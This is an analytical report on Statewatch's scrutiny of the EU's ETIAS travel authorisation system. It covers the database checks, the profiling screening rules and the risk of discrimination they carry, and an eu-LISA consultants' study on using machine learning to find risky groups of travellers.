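# Statewatch's scrutiny of ETIAS: automated risk screening and profiling of visa-exempt travellers to the EU

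## What ETIAS is, and how it checks travellers against EU databases

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is a planned European Union scheme for screening people who do not need a visa to visit the Schengen area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. These visitors will have to apply online before a stay of up to 90 days, much as visitors to the United States already do under its ESTA scheme. Software will compare each application with police and migration databases, and officials will examine any application that produces a match. The Government of the Netherlands counts 59 visa-exempt countries whose citizens will need an authorisation, and 30 European countries that will require it. The EU passed the law in 2018, but the system had not opened by October 2026, so claims about its effects on travellers are predictions.

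Statewatch, a civil-liberties organisation run by a British charity, has followed ETIAS since the legislation was proposed. It relies mostly on official documents, including published laws and studies as well as internal documents that it requests from EU bodies or obtains through leaks, many of which it then publishes. Its main study of the scheme, *Automated Suspicion* (Jones, 2020), traces a traveller's data from the application to the journey home. *Frontex and interoperable databases* (Jones, Lanneau and Maccanico, 2023) examines what the EU border agency, Frontex, can do with the same data. Statewatch has also covered ETIAS in news reports, up to *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* in April 2026. A typical report, from January 2024, drew on progress papers that Frontex and the EU police agency Europol had sent to member governments. Both agencies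 blamed delays on eu-LISA, the EU agency that builds the databases.

### The application

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) requires applicants to give their names (including aliases and surname at birth), date and place of birth, sex, nationalities, parents' first names, passport details, contact details and the country they mean to visit first. They also state their level of education, from none to higher education, and pick their occupation from a fixed list of job groups. An official may ask for the exact job title and employer only if the application goes to manual review. The system also records the IP address the form came from.

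Applicants then answer three questions about their past. The first is about criminal convictions. In the 2018 text, it covers the previous ten years, or twenty for terrorist offences, and a 2021 amendment reworded it. The second is whether they have stayed in a war or conflict zone in the previous ten years, and why. The third is about orders to leave a country. Anyone who answers yes to any of these gets further multiple-choice questions.

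The 2018 law set a fee of €7 and waived it for people under 18 or over 70. The fee is now €20, as the Slovenian Police state on their information page, although *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) still gave it as €7 in October.

ETIAS takes no fingerprints. The summary of *Automated Suspicion* can leave the opposite impression, because Jones wrote there that all travellers, including children from the age of six, would have fingerprints and photographs taken. Jones's chapter on applications states that ETIAS stores no biometrics, which are collected for other systems. Visa-exempt travellers give four fingerprints and a photograph at the border for the Entry/Exit System (EES), which logs when short-stay visitors arrive and leave. The age of six comes from changes to the visa rules that were under negotiation when Jones wrote.

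### The automated comparison

Once the form is complete and the fee paid, the system opens a file, links it to any earlier application by the same person and queries the databases through a common search portal. A match between the application and a record is called a "hit". The table follows the list of checks in the European Parliament and Council's 2018 law, plus the criminal-records check added by their *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152* (2021). "Assessment" means that an official weighs the hit and may still approve the application.

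| Database | What it holds | What the query looks for | Effect of a confirmed hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schengen Information System (SIS) | Police and border alerts | Passport reported lost, stolen, misappropriated or invalidated | Refusal |
| SIS | As above | Alert refusing the applicant entry or stay | Refusal |
| SIS | As above | Arrest or extradition alert; for a minor, an arrest or entry alert on the parent or guardian | Assessment |
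| EES | Entries and exits of short-stay visitors | Overstay, present or past; refusal of entry | Assessment |
| Visa Information System (VIS) | Visa applications | Short-stay visa refused, annulled or revoked | Assessment |
| Eurodac | Asylum seekers and, increasingly, irregular migrants | Any registration | Assessment |
| ECRIS-TCN | Which member states hold convictions of non-EU nationals | Terrorism or other listed serious offences | Assessment |
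| ETIAS itself | Earlier applications | Earlier refusal, revocation or annulment; same passport under another identity | Assessment |
| Europol data | The police agency's own files | Any correspondence | Assessment |
| Interpol SLTD | Stolen and lost travel documents | The applicant's passport | Assessment |
| Interpol TDAWN | Travel documents linked to Interpol notices | The applicant's passport | Assessment |

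Alongside these queries, the system runs a profiling algorithm, called the screening rules, and compares applications with a new watchlist of suspects. Only the screening rules use applicants' education and occupation. Family members of EU citizens with free-movement rights pay no fee and are exempt from the overstay and Eurodac checks, and officials cannot refuse them as an immigration risk.

Under the amended text reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)4* (2021), a partial match between some of an applicant's data and a record is enough for a hit if it meets certain conditions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to set out those conditions separately, and they matter to people whose names are common or spelled inconsistently.

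The system also runs a separate search of SIS that has little to do with whether the applicant may travel. It looks for alerts on missing persons, people a court wants to hear, and people the police want to check, sometimes covertly, at a border. If staff confirm a match, the police contact office of the country that issued the alert receives the applicant's name, home address, first country of stay and, where given, the address there, so the police learn where the person plans to go.

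### Who decides

If there is no hit, the system issues the authorisation automatically, but it cannot refuse an application on its own. According to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, the procedure takes a few minutes.

A hit sends the file to the ETIAS Central Unit, which Frontex runs around the clock. Its staff have 12 hours to check whether the record matches the applicant. If they find that the hit is false and there are no others, they delete it and the system issues the authorisation. If the match holds, or they are still unsure, the file goes to an ETIAS National Unit, the responsible authority in one of the participating countries. Files flagged only because the applicant answered yes to a background question also go to a National Unit. The country that supplied the matching data normally handles the case. If no member state supplied it, as with an Interpol hit, the country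 the applicant plans to visit first handles the case.

The National Unit must then decide within 96 hours of the application's submission. It can extend this deadline by asking for documents, which the applicant must send within ten days, or, as a last resort, by calling the applicant to an interview, held by video if the nearest consulate is more than 500 kilometres away. It must then decide within 96 hours of receiving the documents, or 48 hours of the interview. The unit can refuse the authorisation, grant it, or grant it with a flag, visible only to border guards, that recommends a closer check on arrival. A normal authorisation lasts three years or until the passport expires, but does not guarantee entry.

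Only two database hits, both from SIS, compel a refusal: the passport alert and the alert refusing entry or stay. The European Parliament and Council added other compulsory grounds. When data from several countries triggered the hits, the National Unit in charge must consult the others, and must refuse the application if any of them gives a negative opinion. If a country doesn't reply within 60 hours, it is treated as having approved. A hit marked "assessment" in the table can therefore still lead to a compulsory refusal. The only alternative is an authorisation valid for limited territory, which a country may exceptionally issue on humanitarian or similar grounds. A National Unit may overrule Europol's opinion if it records why. National Units also refuse applicants who ignore a request for documents or miss an interview, and those whose data or statements leave officials with "reasonable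 and serious doubts".

The core of the official case for the system is that a person makes every decision to refuse, remains free to approve the application after most hits, and should never need to see most applications at all. Politis' *ETIAS Delayed Again With No New Launch Date* (2026) repeats the expectation that most applications will take minutes. Border guards are already supposed to check everyone who crosses the external border against SIS and databases of lost and stolen documents, so for those records ETIAS lets travellers learn of a problem earlier, when they may not yet have bought a ticket.

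### Errors in the records

Human review helps only if the reviewers can see what is wrong, and Statewatch doubts that they will. Jones relied on two official audits. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency reported in 2018 that all the large EU databases then in existence had data quality problems. In the visa database (VIS), it found "significant amounts" of inaccurate data, as well as fingerprints attached to the wrong person's file, which produced false matches. A year later, the European Court of Auditors found serious quality problems in VIS, SIS and Eurodac. In April 2020, well after the EU had passed the laws that link the databases, the Council presidency circulated a paper calling for a roadmap on data standards.

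The misfiled fingerprints matter less here than wrong names, dates and statuses, because ETIAS searches by name, birth details and passport number. As Jones reports them, neither audit gives an error rate that could be used to estimate how many applicants would be wrongly stopped.

The Central Unit checks whether a record belongs to the applicant, which should catch cases where a traveller merely shares a name with somebody wanted for arrest. It does not check whether the record is accurate. If a border post fails to log a tourist's departure, for example, the EES will show an overstay, and the Central Unit will confirm the match and send the file to a National Unit with the mistake intact. The National Unit can at least ask the applicant for evidence. If the mistake is an SIS entry ban, however, the National Unit has no discretion, and the applicant has to dispute the alert with the country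 that entered it. Jones notes that ETIAS keeps refused applications for five years, and a new application by the same person will register a hit on the earlier refusal, although the law forbids an automatic second refusal.

Linking the databases also creates new work for officials. A tool called the Multiple Identity Detector will compare the identity data in each new file with the other systems and mark possible duplicates. An official must then decide whether a match reflects a changed name, fraud, or two people with similar details. The identity data goes into a shared store, the Common Identity Repository, which will have room for 300 million records at first and which police can use for identity checks inside the EU. Jones objects that this breaks purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose should not be used for an incompatible one. He quotes the Commission's view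 in 2010 that a single system with many purposes would be "a gross and illegitimate restriction" of privacy rights. The repository is less intrusive than the system the Commission described, since other data, such as occupation and convictions, stays in ETIAS. But his objection still holds, because anyone who fills in the travel form is also enrolling in a police identification system.

### Interpol's lost-passport database

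Interpol's SLTD database depends on what national governments report to it, and some governments have used it against their critics. Jones took his examples from the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a human rights group founded by Turkish exiles. In July 2017, staff removed the journalist Sevgi Akarçesme from a flight from Brussels to New York just before departure because Turkish authorities had filed a false report on her passport. The basketball player Enes Kanter was detained at a Romanian airport for the same reason, after narrowly avoiding arrest in Indonesia.

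Jones concluded that ETIAS would automatically refuse anybody whose passport appears in SLTD, and he raised this again in his closing pages as a particular concern. He misread the law, under which only a document alert in SIS compels refusal. The European Parliament and Council put the Interpol check among those that a National Unit has to assess, and the list of grounds for refusal mentions only SIS. The Turkish cases also don't directly involve ETIAS, because Turkish citizens need a visa for the Schengen area and would instead go through the parallel checks planned for visas. The same abuse would affect ETIAS if the government of a visa-exempt country reported a dissident's passport.

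Jones's question of whether officials will believe an Interpol record or a lone individual remains open. A National Unit with a few days and no contacts in the country concerned may well take the record at face value, and the 2018 text contains no guidance on recognising a political report. EU lawmakers did address a related danger, that the search itself could show a hostile government where its target was heading. The 2018 law required that Interpol queries reveal nothing to the owner of an alert. Under the 2021 amendment, in the text given by EU Monitor, ETIAS must not query the Interpol databases at all if that secrecy cannot be ensured.

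### Appeals

A refused applicant can appeal in the country that refused them, under that country's law. Jones expected this to work badly because rights will differ between states and applicants will have to navigate a foreign legal system in a language they may not speak. The law obliges the National Unit to explain the procedure in an official language of the applicant's country, but this does not help the applicant at the hearing itself.

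The refusal notice names the legal ground that applied, which can be as bare as "poses a security risk". This was a serious gap when Jones wrote, but the 2021 amendment narrowed it by giving appellants access to their application file, within the limits of data protection law. A gap remains when another country's negative opinion forced the refusal. The deciding unit then need not record its own reasons, and during the review only the two National Units can see the opinion. The appellant must challenge a judgment made by officials in one country in the courts of another, and someone planning a short holiday will probably travel elsewhere instead.

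### Delays and missing paperwork

The start of ETIAS has been delayed for years. In March 2025, EU home affairs ministers agreed to start the EES that October and ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission (2025). The EES completed its rollout on 10 April 2026, with long queues and software faults at major crossing points. The EU wants the EES to be stable before it adds ETIAS, so it dropped the late-2026 date. VisasNews, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that eu-LISA's management board discussed the start of ETIAS on 17 June. At that point the official portal still listed late 2026. The portal's wording later changed, and The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* (2026) found that the new version no longer gave a starting quarter.

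On 12 August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) called the postponement indefinite. The Commission confirmed to the consumer magazine Which? that it had set no new date (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). Officials were due to present a revised timetable in September, but in mid-October Corry found that the portal still gave no date and thought a launch before 2027 unlikely. By then, the travel association ABTA and Frontex had counted more than 150 fake or misleading ETIAS websites.

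Statewatch also highlighted a data protection obstacle in Frontex's report of 31 March 2026 on its preparations. EU law requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned, before an authority starts processing of this kind. Frontex reported that ETIAS did not yet have an impact assessment, guidelines or privacy notices, and that the resulting compliance risk had grown since its earlier reports. It blamed the "persistence of legal uncertainty" on the Commission, whose legal guidance had been due since 2024. Statewatch asked the Commission whether it had delivered the guidance or had a reason for the delay, and got no reply.

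The complaint comes from the agency that will run the Central Unit, so it is hard to dismiss as campaigning. However, the report covers April to September 2025, and the work may have progressed since.

A court case could also disrupt the timetable. The Belgian organisation Ligue des droits humains has challenged Belgium's law implementing ETIAS, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has to decide whether that law respects purpose limitation. The dispute is about how broadly Belgium defines a security risk. Its definition covers any threat to public order, internal security or the international relations of a member state. The 2018 Regulation defines the term in almost the same words, so a ruling against the Belgian text would be hard to limit to Belgium.

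## How the screening rules single out travellers, and the risk of discrimination

The ETIAS screening rules can flag a traveller even if no authority holds a record about them, which a database search cannot do. Article 33 of the 2018 Regulation describes the rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". Officials write down combinations of traits that they associate with a risk, and the software produces a hit when an application matches one of them. Someone with a clean record and a valid passport can therefore be sent to manual review because other people of the same age, nationality and occupation have overstayed.

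The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, questioned the use of profiling in ETIAS before the plan became law. Statewatch's *European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)* (2017) quotes the EDPS's warning that profiling raises "serious technical, legal and ethical questions" about transparency and accuracy. The EDPS also asked the Commission for convincing evidence that ETIAS needed profiling. Parliament and the Council kept profiling in the final law.

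### From statistics to a hit

The Regulation bases screening on three risks. Belgium's constitutional court quoted their definitions in a judgment on the country's ETIAS law (Cour constitutionnelle, *Arrêt n° 162/2025*, 2025). The definition of a security risk is broad enough to include any threat to public policy, and is now before the Court of Justice. An illegal immigration risk means that a traveller may not meet the ordinary conditions for entry and stay. A high epidemic risk covers diseases with epidemic potential, and other contagious diseases against which member states protect their own nationals.

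No computer can match an application against "a threat to public policy", so Article 33 provides for several steps in between. The Commission first has to define the risks more closely in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. It must work from:

- Entry/Exit System statistics that show abnormal rates of overstaying or refusal of entry for a group of travellers;
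- ETIAS's own statistics on groups with abnormal rates of refused authorisations;
- correlations between answers on the application form and later overstays or refusals of entry;
- evidence from member states about security threats, and about abnormal overstay and refusal rates in their own territory;
- disease reports from member states, the EU's disease control centre and the World Health Organization.

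The Commission adopted this act on 23 November 2021. The European Parliament's *Further defining security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risks* (2021), a summary of the decision, presents it mostly as a method for finding risky groups. The ETIAS Central Unit estimates how many people overstay or are refused, identifies groups with abnormally high rates, and works out the "sets of characteristics" that define them. Member states also submit their own analyses. For a security threat, they must describe past incidents and their frequency, list the known facts, and give the characteristics of the travellers they associate with the threat. They review these analyses, which contain no personal data, every six months.

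Article 33 sets no threshold for "abnormal". If 1% of all travellers overstayed and 2% of some group did, that group's rate would be double the average, but 98% of its members would still have gone home on time.

The Commission then names the specific risks in an implementing act, after a committee of member-state representatives gives its opinion. The Commission must review these risks at least every six months. The Central Unit uses them to write the specific risk indicators. Each indicator combines data that may include age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education, and job group. An invented example is "men aged 25 to 34, of nationality X, who live in city Y and work in construction". The software compares every application with all the indicators.

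The Central Unit decides on each indicator, but it must consult the ETIAS Screening Board before it creates, changes or deletes one. According to Statewatch's *Travel intelligence*, a chapter of a 2023 report, the board has one representative each from Frontex, Europol and every National Unit. The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board advises the Screening Board, which must consider its recommendations but can disregard them. According to Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*, the five members of this advisory board are Frontex's own Fundamental Rights Officer and representatives of Frontex's consultative forum on rights, the EDPS, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities.

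Outsiders can read the early steps of this process. The Regulation is public, and *The Risks of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska, 2022) directs readers to the delegated decision in the Commission's document register. Parltrack records that the decision completed its procedure and entered into force. Statewatch was therefore wrong about the delegated act when it wrote in 2023 that the Commission had adopted neither that act nor the implementing act. Article 33 contains no duty to publish the indicators, which are what a traveller would most want to see.

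One reason to keep the risk indicators secret is that applicants choose their own job group and education level from a menu, so anyone who knew an indicator could choose a different answer. Nationality, sex and age, the traits people can least change, are harder to fake because they are printed in the passport.

### How many hits would be right

Nobody can measure the accuracy of indicators that have never been used, but an invented example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply and 500 of them pose the risk in question. An indicator matches 60% of those 500 and 1% of everyone else.

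| | Indicator matches | No match | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pose the risk | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Do not pose it | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,295 | 989,705 | 1,000,000 |

Only 300 of the 10,295 hits, about 3%, are correct. The indicator in this example is fairly good, but the risk is so rare that even 1% of the harmless applicants far outnumber the people officials are looking for. For half the hits to be correct, the indicator would have to match just 0.03% of harmless applicants.

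A defender of the system could fairly answer that the indicator is useful. One applicant in 2,000 poses the risk, compared with about one in 34 among those flagged. That helps officials decide whom to check first, provided that the check takes little effort and is fair. The result also depends heavily on the risk being targeted. If 5% of applicants were future overstayers, the same indicator would be right about three times in four. Indicators for terrorism or serious crime, which involve very few applicants, are most likely to overwhelm officials with false hits.

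The Central Unit's check will catch few of these errors, because the 9,995 harmless people in the example do fit the indicator. Their files then go to a National Unit. They wait days for a decision and may be wrongly refused, which counts against their next application.

Review also exposes the traveller to further searches. According to Belgium's Constitutional Court, security hits there go to a section whose seconded staff come from the police, customs, the civilian and military intelligence services, and the health ministry. These staff give reasoned opinions on the application and may search their own services' national databases to do so. If an applicant is travelling to Brussels, her age, home town and job could therefore lead intelligence officers to look her up.

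### Nationality, residence and race

The Regulation requires officials to keep each indicator "targeted and proportionate" and not to base it solely on sex or age. It also forbids any use of information that reveals a person's colour, race, ethnic or social origin, religion, political opinions, disability, sexual orientation or several other characteristics.

Article 33 sets out the limits in two sentences. The first prohibits screening rules based "solely" on sex or age, and the second bans the use of race or religion altogether. Statewatch quoted the provision as a single sentence in which "solely" seems to cover race and religion too, and the Belgian court's French paraphrase has the same flaw. On that reading, officials could use race as long as they combined it with something else.

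The permitted traits can reveal the forbidden information. Nationality often goes with ethnic origin and religion, and city or district of residence may track them even more closely. Education and job group are close proxies for "social origin". Derave and colleagues concluded that the algorithm "could well have an adverse impact on certain groups of foreign travellers". Chris Jones of Statewatch told the British newspaper i (2024) that the rules will "reinforce the existing racist and discriminatory profiling that takes place at borders".

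The word "reinforce" is apt because a refusal of entry records a border guard's decision, and guards choose whom to question closely. If they question travellers of one nationality more often, they will probably refuse more of them. That nationality then has an abnormal refusal rate, one of the inputs Article 33 prescribes. ETIAS refusals could create a second loop, in which an indicator sends more members of a group to review, some are refused, and the group's refusal rate rises. Overstay figures are less exposed to this because the Entry/Exit System calculates them from dates, though unrecorded exits can distort them too.

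The Guidance Board discussed the proxy problem in its first guidance note, listed in Frontex's public register as *The risk for discrimination in the context of the ETIAS screening rules*. Statewatch reported that the note used Detroit as an example. About 80% of the city's population is African American, so an indicator that picks out Detroit residents will mostly pick out Black travellers, even though nobody's race has been recorded.

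Statewatch also reported that the board gave "nationality" and "country and city of residence" as examples of prohibited indicators. That can't be right as a general statement of the law, because Article 33 lists both among the data from which the Central Unit may build indicators, and an advisory board cannot remove them from that list. Most likely, an indicator may lawfully use nationality or residence unless doing so in effect reveals race or ethnic origin. This reading fits the Detroit example and the reason Statewatch gives for the board's position, which is that these traits may act as proxies.

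It is unclear how closely a characteristic must track race before it "reveals" race. If living in a city that is 80% Black does so, then living in one that is 50% Black might too, as might living in a country where nearly everybody belongs to one ethnic group. A strict reading would rule out nationality for much of the world and leave the Central Unit with few usable indicators, while a lenient one would allow almost any indicator that avoids the word "race".

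Suppose, in the earlier example, that everyone the indicator wrongly matches lives in a city like Detroit, that they reflect its population, and that the minority makes up 12% of all applicants. About 8,000 of the 9,995 false hits would then involve members of the minority. Nearly 7% of minority applicants would face a needless review, compared with roughly 0.2% of other applicants. These figures are invented too, and an indicator that also included age and occupation might do better or worse.

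### Whether the safeguards would catch it

The arguments in defence of the screening rules are that the indicators combine several traits, that officials test them before and after use, and that only a person can refuse an application.

Combining traits helps if each one narrows the group for a reason connected to the risk, but not if the combination simply describes an ethnic group more exactly. Article 33 also requires only "a combination of data including one or several" of the listed items, and sex and age are the only traits for which it bars sole reliance. There is no equally clear ban on an indicator that rests almost entirely on nationality, so opponents would have to argue that such an indicator was disproportionate or a proxy for ethnic origin.

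Human review is less effective for profile hits than for database hits. An official can check whether a database record is accurate, whereas a profile hit shows only that the applicant resembles other people. Applicants can send proof of a job or a return ticket, but they end up having to disprove a prediction. Although review can prevent many wrong refusals, it does not make the burden of being reviewed any more equal.

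That leaves testing as the most important safeguard, and it ran into problems early. The law requires the Central Unit to assess each indicator before use and evaluate it afterwards. eu-LISA was supposed to build the software for this, which is the main technical check against bad indicators. Statewatch's *Risk screening and watchlists*, published in January 2024, quotes a Frontex progress report covering April to September 2023. In it, Frontex warned that the tool might arrive late, or might not support "reliable assessments" of the indicators, because eu-LISA and the Central Unit disagreed about what the law required it to do. The law had passed five years earlier. Frontex wrote that a missing or incomplete function would be "a compliance issue", but it listed this as a risk, which doesn't prove that the tool failed.

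Readers know this because of Statewatch. The Council of the European Union's *Frontex report on the ETIAS state of preparation* (2023) and a later report with the same title (2025) were both marked LIMITE, which restricts circulation. Frontex has put the later report, which covers April to September 2025, in its public register.

The Guidance Board has kept working on the problem. *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available*, in the European criminal law journal eucrim, reports that FRA presented a project on the risk of discrimination in the algorithm in 2023. FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets* records that the board discussed the method behind the screening rules and the criteria for testing indicators before use at a meeting in Warsaw in June 2025, less than eighteen months before the planned launch in late 2026. In April 2026, according to FRA,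 the board returned to the subject of testing, both before and after use.

Even well-made tests will lack two kinds of data. ETIAS does not ask applicants about race or religion, so testers cannot tell from its data whether an indicator disproportionately affects Black or Muslim travellers. They would need outside figures, such as the population share used for Detroit. They also cannot know whether a refused traveller would have gone home on time, because she never makes the trip.

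If a test did show discrimination, the Guidance Board could only make a recommendation to the Screening Board, which is also a consultative body. The Central Unit would decide whether to withdraw the indicator. The Guidance Board's influence depends on knowing what the other two bodies are doing. In August 2024, a supervisory committee of the European Data Protection Board complained to the Commission in a letter, *Implementation of the ETIAS* (2024), that the Screening Board was about to adopt rules of procedure that allowed closed sessions without the Guidance Board. The committee pointed out that the Regulation gives the Guidance Board access to all the Screening Board's meetings and files. Sebastian Hümmeler, who signed the letter, became the Guidance Board's chair that November.

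The same letter raised doubts about what travellers will be able to learn. Authorities disagreed on when they could apply the EU's data protection rules for law enforcement instead of the GDPR, its general data protection law. The choice affects how far they can restrict people's rights over their data. The committee thought the law enforcement rules should apply only in very exceptional cases. In November 2025, the Guidance Board issued a second note, also non-binding, on the right to an effective remedy. *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025) summarises the note as covering clear reasons for decisions, access to files, and transparency where a refusal relies on algorithmic profiling.

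### The Belgian case on "security risk"

The case pending at the Court of Justice concerns the definition of a security risk, which is the starting point of the process. Belgium's law of 29 March 2024 refers to the definition in the Regulation, so the case now challenges the Regulation itself. Statewatch described it as a challenge to Belgium's broad definition, but the Cour constitutionnelle's judgment of 4 December 2025 shows that Belgium has no definition of its own.

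The Ligue des droits humains argued that the definition is too broad because it isn't limited to terrorism and serious crime. The Belgian judges were only partly persuaded. They noted that Article 33 requires the Commission to define the risks more closely and that indicators must meet conditions, so the authorities have limited discretion. They added that the European Court of Human Rights accepts less precise laws on national security. But a national court cannot annul an EU regulation, and a court of last instance that doubts its validity has to ask the Court of Justice.

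They referred a single question, published in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-846/25, Ligue des droits humains* (2026). The question is whether the definition breaches the EU's guarantees of privacy and data protection by not stating the purpose of the processing precisely enough. The Ligue had also challenged the screening rules directly, including the possible use of artificial intelligence to set their criteria, but the Belgian court ruled that it had no power to review Article 33. eucrim's *Case C-846/25*, which lists the case at the request stage, mentions those wider complaints in its subject summary, but the question in the Official Journal does not include them.

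The argument that Article 33 cures the vagueness is weaker than it looks, because the 2021 decision, as Parliament summarises it, describes how officials should analyse threats but leaves member states to say which threats they have found. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the Court accepts that the Commission can make the definition precise later, in acts that it may revise every six months. If the Court struck down the definition, the security indicators would lose their legal basis. The immigration and epidemic indicators rest on separate definitions, which the question does not cover.

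## The plan to find risk groups with machine learning, and its legal limits

Before the Central Unit can write an indicator for a group of travellers, someone has to notice that the group overstays unusually often. In 2022 eu-LISA had consultants study how much of this work machine learning could do. Machine learning software derives patterns from past data instead of following rules that people wrote. The result was eu-LISA's 279-page study, *AI in CRRS in the Context of ETIAS and Revised VIS* (2022). CRRS is the Central Repository for Reporting and Statistics, a store of anonymised data from the EU's border and migration databases.

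The consultants, who call themselves only "Lot1" and "the Consortium", discussed possible uses of AI in workshops with Frontex and eu-LISA between March and May 2022. According to a disclaimer on the cover, the text reflects neither eu-LISA's position nor its future decisions. In the copy Statewatch hosts, some thirty pages on the proposed uses are almost empty, apparently redacted, which suggests eu-LISA released it in response to a document request. The technical chapter repeats much of the missing material.

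Discussions of "AI in ETIAS" often conflate three tasks: learning which groups are risky, comparing an application with fixed indicators, and deciding whether the applicant may travel. The consultants proposed seven uses of AI. One was a help chatbot for Central Unit staff, and the other six are divided unevenly among these tasks.

| Job | What the law provides | What the consultants proposed |
|---|---|---|
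| Learning which groups are risky | Officials analyse statistics and write indicators | Software that groups past travellers, searches reports for keywords, compares risk profiles and checks their quality |
| Comparing an application with indicators | Software looks for a match, and the Central Unit verifies it | A model that predicts likely hits |
| Deciding on the application | Automatic approval if there is no hit; otherwise officials decide | No tool that would refuse an applicant |

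### How the software would find a group

RP.01, a package of requirements, covers the search for risky groups. The software would start from historical records in the CRRS. ETIAS would supply applicants' nationality, sex, year of birth, country of residence, education, job group and any grounds for refusal. The EES would add border crossings, overstays and refusals of entry, and VIS would add details of visa applications, such as the purpose of the journey.

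The consultants' list of ETIAS statistics includes the country of residence but not the city, so software using only these statistics could not produce an indicator aimed at residents of Detroit. To link construction work to overstaying, the software would also need a traveller's occupation from ETIAS and the same traveller's overstay record from the EES. The consultants propose merging the systems' data as a first step, but their technical chapter does not explain how to join two anonymised records of one person.

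They favoured clustering, which groups similar records without anyone specifying what to look for. In K-means, one of the three methods they selected, an analyst chooses the number of groups. The software places that many centre points among the records, assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. DBSCAN instead forms groups where records lie close together, and expectation maximisation estimates the probability that a record belongs to each group.

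No natural distance separates one nationality or occupation from another, so whether a Brazilian cook is "closer" to a Japanese cook or to a Brazilian teacher depends on how a programmer turns these categories into numbers.

To compare the results, the consultants proposed scores such as the silhouette coefficient. For a single record, this is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other members of the record's own group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A value near 1 means that the record sits firmly in its group. It reveals nothing about whether people in that group overstay. Officials would have to supply that part, by agreeing on risk levels from low to very high and attaching one to each group.

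The groups would also be very large. The consultants expected accurate results with no more than about six or seven groups, and a million applicants split evenly into seven would make groups of about 143,000 people. In the earlier invented example, 500 in a million applicants pose the risk. Even a group with three times the average share would contain only about 214 of them, alongside more than 142,000 people who do not pose it. The law requires indicators to be targeted, so the Central Unit would have to narrow such a group considerably.

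The consultants seem unsure which method they are proposing. They also call the task "classification" and list decision trees as an example of clustering, although decision trees normally learn from cases people have already labelled. The obvious labels here are past overstays and refusals of entry, so the model would also learn from border guards' choices of whom to question.

### How people would check the result

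RP.02 covers the check before a risk profile goes into use. The consultants define a risk profile as a combination of indicators with a weight and a matching threshold. Officials would label past profiles "normal" or "suspicious", and a model would train on them. The model would then estimate the probability of each label for a new profile and display profiles it rates as suspicious on a dashboard for officials to examine.

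"Suspicious" seems to mean a badly built profile, in which case the tool is a form of quality control. But the wording is inconsistent. The executive summary describes the tool as help with "the examination of the application", and elsewhere "suspicious" describes an incoming group of travellers. On that reading, the tool would add a second layer of profiling on top of the indicators.

Either way, the model would learn to repeat officials' earlier judgements. If officials had accepted a discriminatory profile as normal, the model would probably accept similar ones. The model would also need past profiles to learn from, which ETIAS will not have when it opens. The consultants proposed a similar tool to label profiles already in use as "valid" or "non-valid", using six months of data or less.

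The glossary contains a more useful check. It bases the assessment of new profiles on Bayes' theorem, which relates the number of hits to how common the risk is. Writing "match" for an application that falls within the profile's threshold, the formula is

P(match) = P(match | risk) × P(risk) / P(risk | match).

With the earlier example's figures, this is 60% × 0.05% / 2.9%, or about 1.03%. Officials could use the formula before launch to see how many people a profile would stop for each one they want to find. They would need a decent estimate of P(risk), though. Entry and exit records can provide one for overstaying, but nobody has one for terrorism.

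### Errors and bias

The consultants did not test anything, so their study contains no error rates for travellers. They wrote that they could not choose a method for detecting anomalies until someone turned the study into a project and compared the candidates, and they suggested a trial system as a possible next step.

It does list the measures that eu-LISA could use later, including accuracy (the share of all cases that a model gets right), precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds). For most of the tools, the consultants would pick the algorithm with the best scores, and they mention accuracy repeatedly. Accuracy is a poor guide when the risk is rare. The indicator in the earlier example is about 99% accurate, but a model that flagged nobody would be 99.95% accurate. The indicator's precision of 3% gives a much better idea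 of what travellers would experience.

The passage on these measures reads as if the consultants had taken it from another project. It refers to "genuine" and "fake measurements" and to fault-free data that a model wrongly marks as faulty. It also swaps the definitions of false positives and false negatives, a worrying mistake in a plan for software that would help to put people under suspicion.

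The consultants identified the risk of discrimination but did less to address it. They advised against basing indicators "solely, or predominantly" on age or sex, which is stricter than the Regulation's ban on relying solely on them, and recognised that occupation may reveal a person's social group. They required anonymised data, which protects privacy but does not prevent discrimination, because anonymising a record removes the name and leaves the nationality. They also called for criteria to verify that models are free of bias, but the technical chapter contains no such criteria and proposes no comparison of error rates between nationalities or sexes.

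The consultants presented "Unbiased Decisions" as a benefit of AI in an illustration in their summary, but acknowledged in their conclusions that AI cannot automatically ensure non-discrimination. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency published a report on bias in algorithms as the consultants were finishing. The consultants called the report highly relevant but wrote that they had no time to make changes in response to it.

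### What eu-LISA did with the study

The consultants estimated that building all seven tools would take about 2,050 working days. eu-LISA already planned to use machine learning in the CRRS, since the tender specifications contained requirements for it. But the consultants acknowledged that the laws they worked from do not require AI.

Statewatch's main treatment of the subject, by Jones and Lanneau in *Automating Authority* (2025), describes traveller profiling as part of a wider effort to build AI for police and border agencies. They write that eu-LISA "is building tools to algorithmically profile and assess travellers". The ETIAS screening rules fit that description even without machine learning, so the statement does not show that eu-LISA adopted the consultants' plan.

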